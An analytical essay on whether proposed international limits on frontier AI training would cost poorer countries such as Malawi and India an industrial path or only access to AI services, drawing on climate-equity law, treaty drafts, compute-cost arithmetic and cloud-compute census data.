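# Whether AI Restraint Costs Poorer Nations Development or Only Access

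## The climate argument and the question it raises about AI

Researchers and campaigners have proposed that governments halt, cap or slow the development of more powerful artificial intelligence (AI), because they fear that people could lose control of such systems or use them to cause a catastrophe. An agreement to do so would affect even countries that have never built an advanced AI system. In climate negotiations, poorer countries have objected for more than thirty years that rich countries grew rich burning coal and oil and now want everyone else to hold back. Whether poorer countries could make the same objection to a limit on AI depends on what they would lose.

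Malawi is a low-income country of about 21 million people, most of whom live from farming. India is a middle-income country of more than 1.4 billion with a large software industry. Both are poorer nations in the broad sense that includes middle-income countries. If the world stopped building more powerful general AI, would either of them lose a factory it would have built, or a service it would have bought? Losing a factory means losing wages, profits, tax revenue and skills. Losing a service means losing its benefit to users, minus what they would have paid for it. Both losses are real, but they have different remedies, and the answer may differ between India and Malawi.

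### What restraint would stop

General AI can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, such as writing, programming and answering medical questions. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as reading X-rays or forecasting the weather. A frontier model is a general AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. AI restraint means an agreement or policy that halts, caps or slows the development of more capable general AI. In its plain form, it applies to models that nobody has built yet, so people could keep using existing ones.

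To train a model, a developer starts with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, feeds it enormous quantities of text and other data, and adjusts the numbers until the network predicts that data well. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a farmer's question about a maize disease, is called inference. Training and inference both take computing power, or compute, which engineers count in single arithmetic operations, called FLOP.

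A common rule of thumb for language models gives the scale of the difference. If a model has N parameters and its developer trains it on D tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then

training ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP, and inference ≈ 2 × N FLOP per token.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the training run uses as much arithmetic as 30 billion answers. These numbers are illustrative, and designs vary, but the gap is why a country that cannot train such a model may still have many people using it. It is also why people who design restraints on AI tend to target training, which requires so much computing for a single task.

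A user in Malawi can reach a foreign model in two ways. Usually the developer runs the model in its own data centres and people send it questions over the internet, for free or for a fee. The developer can then raise the price, change the product or close the account. Some developers instead release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone who owns or rents suitable hardware can run and adapt the model without asking again. Users of these models avoid the expense of training only as long as some developer keeps training and publishing them.

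### Development as a right, and duties that differ

The climate argument draws on the Declaration on the Right to Development, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 4 December 1986 with 146 states in favour, eight abstaining and only the United States against. Under Article 1, every person and all peoples are "entitled to participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" economic, social, cultural and political development. Article 3 gives states a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to development. The declaration does not bind states as a treaty would, and lawyers still disagree about what it requires and of whom.

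Article 1, though, refers to participating in, contributing to and enjoying development. People who receive useful goods from abroad may well enjoy development, but it is harder to argue that they participate in it or contribute to it if all the goods are made elsewhere.

Six years later, at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments linked this right to environmental limits. Principle 3 of the Rio Declaration ties the right to development to the needs of both present and future generations. Principle 7 introduces the phrase that has dominated climate diplomacy since: states have "common but differentiated responsibilities". *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026) describes its wording and later use. In Principle 7, developed countries acknowledge a special responsibility on two grounds, the pressure their societies put on the global environment and the "technologies and financial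 resources they command". On the second ground, a country could bear more responsibility even if it had polluted no more than anyone else.

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, also from 1992, turned the principle into treaty law. Its Article 3 commits the parties to protect the climate "on the basis of equity" and according to their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, with developed countries taking the lead. The article no longer gives past pollution as a reason for the differing responsibilities. Rajamani explains that negotiators were more careful with a binding text than with a declaration, and that the United States proposed a series of amendments to keep the principle from becoming general law.

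The convention also sorted countries into groups, as Lemmet describes in *After Belém, rebuilding Rio* (2026). Annex I contains the industrialised countries and the former Eastern bloc. Annex II is a subset of Annex I, 23 countries in 1992, that must also help pay for climate action elsewhere. All other countries, including Malawi, India and China, count as developing. When the parties first met, in Berlin in 1995, they accepted that the developing countries' share of emissions would "grow to meet their social and development needs". The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 accordingly set emission targets only for the industrialised countries. Nitin Desai, a former UN under-secretary-general, relies on the Berlin passage in *Case Remains for 'Common but Differentiated Responsibility' in Climate Mitigation* (The India Forum, 2025).

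The Paris Agreement of 2015 loosened this. Every country now submits a plan and decides for itself what it contains. The agreement keeps the principle but adds the clause "in the light of different national circumstances". States have never agreed on how to measure a fair share. Galvao Ferreira, in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities*, lists the criteria raised in the talks: past or present emissions (total or per head), financial and technical capacity, and stage of development. No climate treaty lists or weights these criteria.

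### Necessities, luxuries and a threshold

The American philosopher Henry Shue gave the best-known argument for giving poor people's emissions priority over rich people's in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993). Many economists of the time wanted a treaty under which every tonne of greenhouse gas counted the same and countries cut emissions wherever it was cheapest. Shue objected that the cheapest tonne to cut might come from a rice paddy that a family depends on for food, while a more expensive one came from somebody's second car. He argued that it is unfair to ask some people to give up necessities so that others can keep luxuries.

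The climate argument starts from the premise that people have a claim to the minimum that a decent life requires. In an economy that runs on fossil fuel, many of them cannot secure that minimum without causing emissions. Any ceiling on the world's emissions therefore has to leave room for those emissions, and cuts have to come from luxuries first.

Shue classifies emissions by their purpose rather than by country, so there are luxury emissions in Delhi and subsistence emissions in Detroit. His distinction also protects less than the governments of developing countries usually ask for. A steel mill that makes girders for export is not obviously anybody's subsistence, though the wages it pays may be. The second step of the argument also holds only while there is no affordable substitute. Shue himself concluded in later work that people need energy rather than emissions, so the poor would no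 longer need to emit if rich countries made clean energy cheap enough. A claim like Shue's can therefore be met by providing what people need in another way. A claim to industrialise is harder to meet this way, because making things is part of what the claimant wants.

The Greenhouse Development Rights proposal protects more than subsistence. Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou, Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict set it out in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (second edition, 2008). It uses a threshold of $7,500 in income per person per year, adjusted for local prices, which they set somewhat above a global poverty line. People below the threshold may put their own development first and owe nothing towards the global effort, while everyone above it owes something, whichever country they live in.

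From there the calculation goes as follows. A country's capacity, C, is its share of all the income in the world above the line. Its responsibility, R, is its share of emissions since 1990, leaving out those that come from consumption below the line. Its share of the global bill is the average of the two:

share = ½C + ½R.

For 2010, this assigned about 33 percent of the cost to the United States, 26 percent to the European Union, 5.5 percent to China and roughly 0.5 percent to India. India then had about 17 percent of the world's people. Well-off Indians still add to India's share, which answers a longstanding complaint that rich minorities avoid responsibility because their compatriots are poor.

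The result depends on the chosen starting date and income line. A starting date earlier than 1990 would shift more of the cost onto the countries that industrialised first, and a lower income line would shift some of it onto middle-income countries. Governments have never adopted the scheme. Still, it is the most explicit statement available of what a right to development could mean under a global limit. Individuals would have a protected right to reach a modest standard of living, and those already above that standard would pay for it.

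### Four premises

Institutions aside, the climate argument has four factual premises and a moral one about fairness. The factual premises are not equally strong, so it helps to check them separately.

**Every country can burn fossil fuel.** The European Commission's emissions database, EDGAR, covers some two hundred countries and territories, and in its *2025 report* (2025) only the Faroe Islands have an entry of zero for fossil carbon dioxide in 2024. Malawi emitted 4.8 million tonnes, India 3,154 million and the United States 4,632 million. The technology is old, and traders will sell the fuel to almost anyone. A cap on emissions therefore limits something a poor country can do. It is much less clear whether a cap on AI would limit anything comparable.

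**Burning fossil fuels has driven growth,** and the record since 1990 fits this well. India's fossil emissions have multiplied by more than five and Viet Nam's by about twenty, according to EDGAR. Over the same period, the share of world output produced by countries outside Annex I rose from 28 to 58 percent, as Lemmet reports from World Bank data. The correlation does not prove causation, but few people doubt that power stations, cement and lorries contributed a lot to this growth.

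The premise is weaker as a statement about the future. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) cites research finding that the spread of solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets around two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. A country starting to develop today has options that Britain did not have in 1850, or China in 1990. But the same analysis projects that India's emissions will grow by 4.4 percent in 2026 while those of China, the United States and the European Union fall, so development that relies on fossil fuels is still happening.

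**All countries share one limited carbon budget.** A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. The gas mixes through the atmosphere and stays there for a very long time, so a tonne emitted in Texas uses up as much of the budget as a tonne emitted in Lilongwe. Whatever one country emits leaves less for the others. Rich countries' past emissions, such as those from Britain's coal, are therefore a grievance because they reduced what countries like Malawi can emit within the limit.

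**Rich countries used most of it.** People repeat this premise most often but measure it least. *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026) compares the main datasets for 1850 to 2024. The Annex I countries account for 62 percent of carbon dioxide emissions, excluding land use. When all greenhouse gases are counted, along with deforestation and other changes in land use, the Annex I share is about half, and the 23 donor countries account for 36 to 39 percent. Attributing the emissions of colonies to the colonial powers adds about five percentage points to the Annex I share of this wider total.

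"Most" is right for fossil carbon dioxide, but the share is close to half when all emissions are counted together. A carbon budget counts carbon dioxide from every source, so the fairest figure here lies between the two. The trend also runs against the premise. Lemmet puts developing countries at 70 percent of yearly greenhouse gas emissions in 2024, up from 39 percent in 1990, and notes that emissions per person in China are now one and a half times those in the European Union.

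But "developing countries" is a broad label, and China accounts for much of that shift. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries hold 49 percent of the world's population but have produced barely 7 percent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, according to Desai's figures in The India Forum. For Malawi, and largely for India, the fourth premise is as strong as ever.

### The budget divided per head

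The Global Carbon Project, an international team of scientists that publishes a yearly account of emissions, released the latest estimate of the budget on 10 November. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C of warming at 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The team expects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, so the budget would last less than four years at that rate.

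The world had 8.18 billion people in 2025, according to EDGAR's *Country Fact Sheet* (2026). An equal split of 150 billion tonnes would give each person a one-time allowance of about 18.3 tonnes. The table compares that allowance with an average person's annual emissions.

| | CO₂ per person per year | Time until 18.3 tonnes are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Australia (2023) | 14.5 tonnes | about 15 months |
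| World (2026) | 5.3 tonnes | about 3½ years |
| India (2023) | 2.1 tonnes | nearly 9 years |
| Malawi (2025) | 0.5 tonnes | about 34 years |

The Australian and Indian figures come from Desai in The India Forum and leave out land use. The Malawian figure is the 11.3 million tonnes reported in Climate Change Tracker's *Malawi's Sources of CO2 Emissions* divided by a population of about 21 million. More than four-fifths of it comes from land use, mainly the clearing and degrading of forest and other land. Counting fossil fuel alone, a Malawian's allowance would last two centuries on Climate Change Tracker's data, but about eighty years on EDGAR's, which put the country's fossil emissions more than twice as high. Even basic statistics are unreliable for a country this poor, but no plausible correction would bring Malawi close to Australia.

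The size of the allowance depends on how much risk one accepts. IGCC's *Summary of Key Findings* (2026), from a separate group of scientists who update the main climate indicators each year, puts the remaining budget for even odds of staying below 1.5°C at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, or about 16 tonnes per person. For an 83 percent chance, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 30 billion tonnes, which is under four tonnes per person, or about three months of the Australian's emissions. The budget for 2°C is much larger. The Global Carbon Project put it at 1,055 billion tonnes in January 2026, or roughly 129 tonnes per person, which would last the Australian nine years and the Indian about sixty. The ratio between those two durations is the same whichever budget one uses.

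Dividing emissions equally per person is a moral choice, and a fairly mild one, because it ignores past emissions. Desai makes this concession deliberately, arguing that the Annex I countries will not accept historical responsibility. Under the proposal in The India Forum, every country would keep its average emissions to 3 tonnes per person per year until it reaches net zero. India is below that limit and Australia is at nearly five times it, so even when past emissions are ignored, the poorer country has room to grow and the richer one has to make deep cuts.

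### What the International Court of Justice said

In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law obliges states to do about climate change. The Court delivered its advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. Such opinions do not bind states, but governments and other courts give them a good deal of weight.

The Court held that the principle of differentiated duties reflects a need to "distribute equitably the burdens of the obligations in respect of climate change". It said states should take into account their historical and current contributions to cumulative emissions, their present capabilities, and their national circumstances, including economic and social development. Rajamani regards the mention of historical contributions as the real advance. Rich countries had kept historical responsibility out of the operative text of every climate treaty.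 The phrase had appeared in only one decision under those treaties, in the preamble to the 2010 Cancun Agreements, which the Mexican chair drafted and presented to exhausted delegates as a final offer.

The Court was more cautious about the principle's legal status. It called the principle a manifestation of equity and a guide to interpreting treaties and customary rules, but added that it "does not establish new obligations". Three judges wrote separately that the Court should have gone further. Judge Xue considered the principle directly applicable as law, and Vice-President Sebutinde thought it should have produced additional obligations for developed countries. Rajamani finds the majority vague on this point and thinks the separate opinions offer little reasoning.

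A poorer country can now cite the Court to argue that past emissions count when states divide up the work of addressing climate change, but not to support a particular number. It also has no obvious place to take a complaint, because, as Galvao Ferreira notes, no body under the Paris Agreement reviews whether an individual country's contribution is fair. The Court extended the principle beyond the treaties that mention it, but only within international environmental law, so anyone who wants to apply it to AI, as some governments and campaigners do, has to argue by analogy.

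### A lost factory or a lost service

In the climate case, the loss of access and the loss of development mostly occur together. A coal-fired power station in India lights homes and also runs nearby mills, so a country that forgoes one loses both a service and some industry. With AI, a country can lose access or development without losing the other.

The first possible loss is an industrial path, meaning growth through a country's own production, firms and skills. For AI this includes training models, hosting data centres and making products, including those that local firms build on someone else's model. The second is access, meaning the ability to use AI systems built elsewhere, on terms the user may not control. A cap on training might stop an Indian laboratory from training a model it was about to build. In Malawi the same cap might not prevent any local production, but clinics and schools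 might miss the improvement that the next generation of foreign models would have brought.

Measuring either loss also requires a baseline to compare the policy against. A halt that leaves existing models running takes nothing away from a Malawian user compared with today, but it takes away a lot compared with a future in which AI keeps improving and stays cheap everywhere. Without restraint, though, developers might also raise prices or withdraw service, or the catastrophe that advocates of restraint worry about might happen, and poor countries would be badly placed to cope with it. Much of the disagreement about fairness is about which of these futures to expect. Benefit sharing, meaning arrangements that give countries without frontier developers a share of AI's products, income or infrastructure, would also change the comparison.

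No single kind of evidence is enough to assess both losses. Drafts of proposed treaties show what a poorer country would have to give up and what it might receive in exchange, but a country loses little from a ban on something it was never going to do. Measurements of computing capacity are therefore important for the industrial path, because they indicate which countries could train a large model. They are a poor guide to access, since inference needs much less computing power than training. National model programmes are a more direct test, because they show what a country with modest means managed to build, how much it relied on foreign models and chips, and whether anyone used the result.

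The best evidence on access comes from field trials, in which researchers give an AI tool to some pupils, patients or farmers and withhold it from others. A good trial measures what a particular tool did for particular people, but it cannot measure the benefits restraint would take away, which would come from models that do not exist yet. Researchers also need records of how many people use a tool, because one that helps everyone who tries it is worth little to a country where hardly anybody can get online.

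Economic models try to estimate both the loss of development and the loss of access. They can also include a possibility with no close parallel in the climate debate, that more powerful AI would itself destroy a path to development by doing the office work that poorer countries now sell abroad. The models' results depend heavily on their assumptions, so it is worth comparing them with data on actual jobs, which are firmer but describe only the AI of the past few years. Government statements are weak evidence of how much a country stands to lose, since governments have reasons to overstate it. But they are good evidence of which loss the country's representatives are complaining about and what they would accept instead, both of which are needed to support an equity claim.

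## Treaty drafts: what restraint would forbid and allow a poorer country

No government has signed an agreement to halt or cap the development of general AI. Researchers and campaigners have made proposals, and in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies made a looser call for a slower pace. The proposals differ so much that India could lose a national laboratory or almost nothing, depending on which one was adopted.

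Most treaty drafts start with a cap on training, which forbids anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. A ban on research would also restrict people who have little compute, because a mathematician with a laptop can work out how to train a model with less of it. Some proposals restrict release, so a developer may finish a model but cannot sell it or publish its weights until it passes a test. That affects users directly, especially those who depend on open-weight models. Governments can also restrict the sale of AI chips. A country without chips cannot train or run a model on its own soil, though its people can still use models hosted in foreign data centres.

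### The most detailed draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a fifteen-article treaty that combines a training cap, a research ban and chip controls. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could wipe out humanity if anyone built it with today's methods. Scher and colleagues call their thresholds best guesses, but the numbers are specific enough to use.

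Under the draft, anyone in a member country may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must use only techniques on an approved list, open its training code and data to examination, and then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be on site. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal. The ceiling is lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that existed before the agreement. An Indian company that wanted to train a mid-sized model would therefore need signatures from both an American and a Chinese official.

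The draft enforces this by controlling hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, must be kept at a declared site that inspectors can enter. Owners keep their chips and may still use them for permitted work, such as running existing models.

Sixteen H100s could produce about 275,000 answers a day using the earlier illustrative model, which has 100 billion parameters and needs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per answer. This assumes each chip manages only 4 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, since chips work less efficiently when answering questions than when training. A Malawian ministry that could afford the sixteen chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, could run a large open-weight model for its clinics without being subject to inspection.

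The ministry could also adapt the model. By the rule of thumb for training, it could use 10²² FLOP to train the same model on 17 billion more tokens of text without approval. That is almost certainly more digital text than exists in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language. Most of what a small country might want to do with an existing model therefore stays legal, but building a competing model does not.

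### The price of a banned model

On the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use in training, an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. It spends much of that time waiting for data, so a reasonable figure for useful work is 4 × 10¹⁴. Reaching the cap on a single chip would take

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 694,000 hours.

A developer would spread those hours over many chips. The table assumes a round rent of $2 per chip-hour. Real prices may well be higher or lower, and the cost would change in proportion.

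| Training compute | What the draft forbids above this level | Computing cost | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Training without approval | about $14,000 | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Further training of pre-agreement models | about $140,000 | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | All training, apart from authorised exceptions | about $1.4 million | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times of 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. They assume the developer uses less precise 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, and runs it at half its top speed. Under these assumptions, the largest permitted run would cost about $560,000.

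Buying the hardware costs more. To finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within 90 days at the slower speed, a developer needs about 320 chips. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, the chips cost about $10 million, excluding the building and the power supply. Salaries, data and failed trial runs are extra and could easily exceed the cost of the final run. Still, this is the price of a hospital or a stretch of motorway. Malawi would struggle to justify it, but many middle-income states could pay it if they could get the engineers and the chips. A cap this low therefore restricts more than a handful of rich companies.

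A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model with 30 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek used three times as much compute to train DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models available in August 2025. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

The draft leaves those models in use. Their developers could not train successors, but they could keep selling access to systems that a newcomer could not legally imitate. The climate grievance about past emissions is similar, because early movers keep what they gained before the rule existed. The comparison is imperfect because some of the models above the line have open weights that an Indian firm could build products on, whereas the gains from Britain's nineteenth-century emissions can't be copied that way.

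Even the promise that existing models stay available is conditional. If inspectors cannot be sure what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off. Scher and colleagues expected this to be manageable because running the models available in August 2025 did not obviously help anyone build superintelligence. They write that once models can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty signed in 2027 might have to restrict models that people in poorer countries already use, even though the same treaty signed in 2025 would have left them alone.

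### Why the ban on research matters for price

A cap on compute alone would not work for long. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less arithmetic, and the draft relies on an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 243 times less in five years, or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 chips could do in about a week without anyone noticing.

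The draft bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban covers methods for training on scattered computers, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Members may not fund, teach or publish research that the treaty's technical body classes as prohibited. The commentary extends the ban to better algorithms for inference.

A country with few chips would hope to catch up by using methods that need less compute. Such methods are also how a service too expensive for a rural clinic today becomes affordable in three years. A compute cap without a research ban would let these methods keep improving, which would defeat the cap's purpose. With the ban, AI would stay closer to its present price as well as its present ability, and the price matters more to a clinic in Malawi than to a bank in London. Scher and colleagues say they are not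 excited about restricting research, but they argue that limiting only compute or only algorithms lets capabilities grow through the other. That argument is hard to answer if one accepts their view of the danger.

The draft allows and encourages research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical body may authorise training above the cap for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The draft would not restrict a programme that recognises cassava disease in photographs. But a tutor that can discuss any school subject in Chichewa needs a general model, which could improve only within the limits.

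### Members, outsiders and those who decide

The council that governs the agreement starts with two members, the United States and China. Each can veto decisions, and together they can amend the treaty for everyone. Other countries may attend a review conference every three years and propose changes, but the council doesn't have to adopt them. Only council members pay into the regular budget, so poorer countries would at least get the inspections for free.

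Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as practical because these two countries lead in AI, no agreement works without them, and a small council can act quickly. They would allow more members, but expect these to be states with significant power or some influence over AI development. India might qualify, but Malawi seems unlikely to.

A country could not easily avoid these limits by staying out of the treaty. Members must refuse to sell AI chips to non-members unless the technical body authorises the sale. Any unauthorised training above the limits, which a run costing $1.4 million could exceed, counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, even in a country that never signed. Under the draft, members may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, may sabotage or bomb the equipment, provided that the action is necessary and proportionate.

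Poorer countries could not have an exemption like the one they got under the Kyoto Protocol, for the same reason that the terms are so severe. If one country could train models that were banned everywhere else, developers would have a strong reason to move there. Scher and colleagues think a single project anywhere could kill everybody. If so, an exemption for poorer countries would undo the whole agreement. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or comes only from much larger models, has less reason to refuse an exemption.

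The main benefit of joining is avoiding these penalties. A member country may own large clusters under supervision and buy chips from other members with a presumption of approval. Machines for making AI chips are harder to get because the council must approve each transfer, even between members. The council may also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips, which would probably raise their price and force out the poorest buyers first.

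The accompanying paper describes access to AI infrastructure as a benefit that could encourage countries to join, but none of the draft treaty's fifteen articles obliges anybody to provide it. The preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, on the model of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons. Article IV of the nuclear treaty goes further by committing members that are able to do so to help develop peaceful nuclear energy, with consideration for "the needs of the developing areas of the world". A poorer country can cite this commitment, although critics have long complained about how little it delivered.

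An appendix on early steps suggests pooling resources so that countries can benefit from AI without fully independent programmes. That could be a good arrangement for Malawi. But a government that wants its own programme for the firms and skills that come with it would be giving up that route to industrial development in return for access to AI.

### Thresholds from $1,400 to $14 million

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares recent proposals and finds thresholds for international control ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $1,400 to $14 million of computing on the assumptions used above. Controls at the lowest threshold would apply even to a doctoral student, while those at the highest would exempt universities and most start-ups and let a poorer country build a modest national model without needing permission.

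Some of these proposals would let a single international laboratory train models with more compute than anyone else may use. One sets the limit for everyone else at 10²³ FLOP and bans all development, even by the laboratory, above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A shared laboratory could keep improving the models that poorer countries use. It would also concentrate the most advanced work in one institution, taking it away from national laboratories in rich and poor countries alike. How much a poorer country benefited would depend on who ran the laboratory and on what terms it shared the results.

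PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes a treaty for all UN members that would stop the training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, unless its safety can be guaranteed. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than a trillion parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The last test is now by far the strictest. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a third of that compute and outperforms the original GPT-4 on most standard tests, so the proposal would cover models trained with far less compute than its FLOP threshold.

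PauseAI would also require an international agency's approval for each release and for any training run above a certain size. Its example threshold, one billion parameters, is tiny by current standards. The agency might grant approval, but a developer in a poorer country would have to seek it from the outset. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis, would remain exempt.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, is much less specific and sets no threshold. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted by Scher and colleagues. Read literally, it would not deny a poorer country any model that anyone has built so far, or any that the country could plausibly build soon. But nobody can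 predict how much training will produce superintelligence, so a government enforcing the statement would have to set a limit on training with some margin of safety. How much the poorer country lost would depend on that limit.

### Audits and a slower pace

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models, security and management to audits. Public AI safety institutes would carry out the most sensitive tests, and governments would pause a model's development only if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. Of the treaty proposals, this could be the one under which a country that builds no large models loses the least, because models that pass would keep improving and could keep reaching its users.

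A poorer country that does build such models would have to rely on someone to audit them. In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues listed safety institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, and noted Chinese bodies that do similar work. They also report a suggestion for regional institutes to serve states without their own. Testing is a small burden only if someone nearby can do it. Otherwise, a developer in Lagos could wait months behind larger companies.

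They also discuss two ways of persuading countries to join. One is benefit sharing, which they expect to attract states that are not at the frontier of AI. The other is a certificate system in which certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Either could bring Malawi into the agreement, benefit sharing by adding to its access and certificates by threatening that access. They say global inequality is outside the scope of their paper, so they do not work out what either method would mean for a poorer country.

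On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking for a global slowdown. Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him the same day. Amodei wanted independent auditors and international cooperation on rules, and added that "progress will still seem fast". Ten days later, ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) described Amodei and Altman as still pursuing advances in their own technology.

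A slower pace would delay users' access to better models. If the leading companies took three years over what would otherwise take two, a teacher in Malawi would get the better model a year late. Developers in poorer countries might gain, since a laboratory that is behind can catch up more easily when the leaders hold back. They would lose that advantage if the slowdown applied to everyone, as a fixed cap does, because they would have to slow down too.

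Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, does not think pacing is enough. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to license AI companies and hold them liable for harm. He also wants to halt work on AI that improves itself and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from national markets. A large market such as India could change a company's behaviour by excluding it. If Malawi excluded a company, the company would hardly notice, and Malawians would lose the service. The measure would do much less harm to a small country if larger ones adopted it first.

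According to the same statement, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI when world leaders met at the UN that week. All the treaty drafts need American participation, so the strictest are currently the least likely to take effect.

### Five years or for ever

The burden of a limit also depends on how long it lasts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when governments should relax a compute cap like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. He reviewed a range of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that sets criteria for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover members that want to leave early.

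Finke argues that a fixed end date is easy to verify but may arrive while the danger is as great as ever, and that developers could prepare to race as soon as it passes. A test of whether the world is ready would follow the risk more closely, but nobody has yet agreed on one. He therefore recommends a limit of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the limit by two years or let it lapse. In his scenario, the NATO countries and China sign, and all other countries face pressure to join.

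A simple calculation shows how much the duration matters. Suppose that the next generation of models would bring a country the same benefit every year from now on, and that people value benefits 5 percent less for each year they have to wait. A limit of L years that merely postpones the benefit costs a fraction

1 − e^(−0.05 × L)

of its total value. That is 22 percent for five years, 30 percent for seven and 39 percent for ten. A permanent limit costs all of it. The calculation assumes that progress resumes where it stopped, and it leaves out whatever harm the limit prevents. It also treats a delay as a loss that people make up later, which is untrue for a patient who needed the better diagnosis this year.

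For a country's own AI industry, the difference is larger still. A five-year halt would hold back an Indian laboratory and its competitors alike. The laboratory could spend the time training engineers and adapting open-weight models, and might end the halt closer to the leaders than it began. Under a permanent cap, the leaders would keep their pre-agreement models, and nobody else could ever legally train an equal, although those models would age and a country could still do well by building products on open-weight ones.

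The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues say a halt could last decades and suggest conditions for lifting it, including years of proven success in making AI safe and firm controls on its misuse. Under Finke's scheme, the conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Neither proposal includes the burden on poorer countries as a reason to relax the limit. Under the institute's draft, the limit could rise only if America and China both agreed, so either could keep it in place against everyone else's wishes. A member may leave with twelve months' notice, but it must give up its large clusters or let inspectors see them disabled, and it can still face sanctions or force if it later trains above the cap.

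An expiry date gives some protection against temporary restraint becoming permanent, though a weak one. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty entered into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. India never signed it, objecting that the treaty let five countries keep the weapons it denied to everyone else.

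## Measurements of who can train large models

Few countries could train a frontier model even if no treaty stopped them. The usual count is two, the United States and China. That is about right for the largest models, but too low for the smaller ones that the strictest treaty drafts would also forbid.

### The Oxford census

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, made the first attempt to map by country the AI compute that anyone can rent. They looked at six cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. These companies group their data centres into regions, and customers must choose a region and can see which chips it offers. In October 2023 the researchers recorded which of five Nvidia AI chips were available in each region.

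They then sorted countries by the best chip on offer. Countries in the "Compute North" had at least one cloud region with the A100, from 2020, or the H100, from 2023, which developers use to train large models. Those in the "Compute South" had nothing better than the V100, from 2017, which is slow for training but adequate for inference. The remaining countries, the "Compute Desert", had no AI chips in any of these clouds.

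| Group | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 17 | United States, China, Japan, France, India |
| Compute South | 13 | Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | All others | Malawi, the Philippines, Norway |

The six companies had 187 cloud regions, and 101 of these offered AI chips: 27 in China, 22 in the United States and 52 in the other 28 countries. Only nine regions had the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. South Africa was the only African country with a cloud region of any kind.

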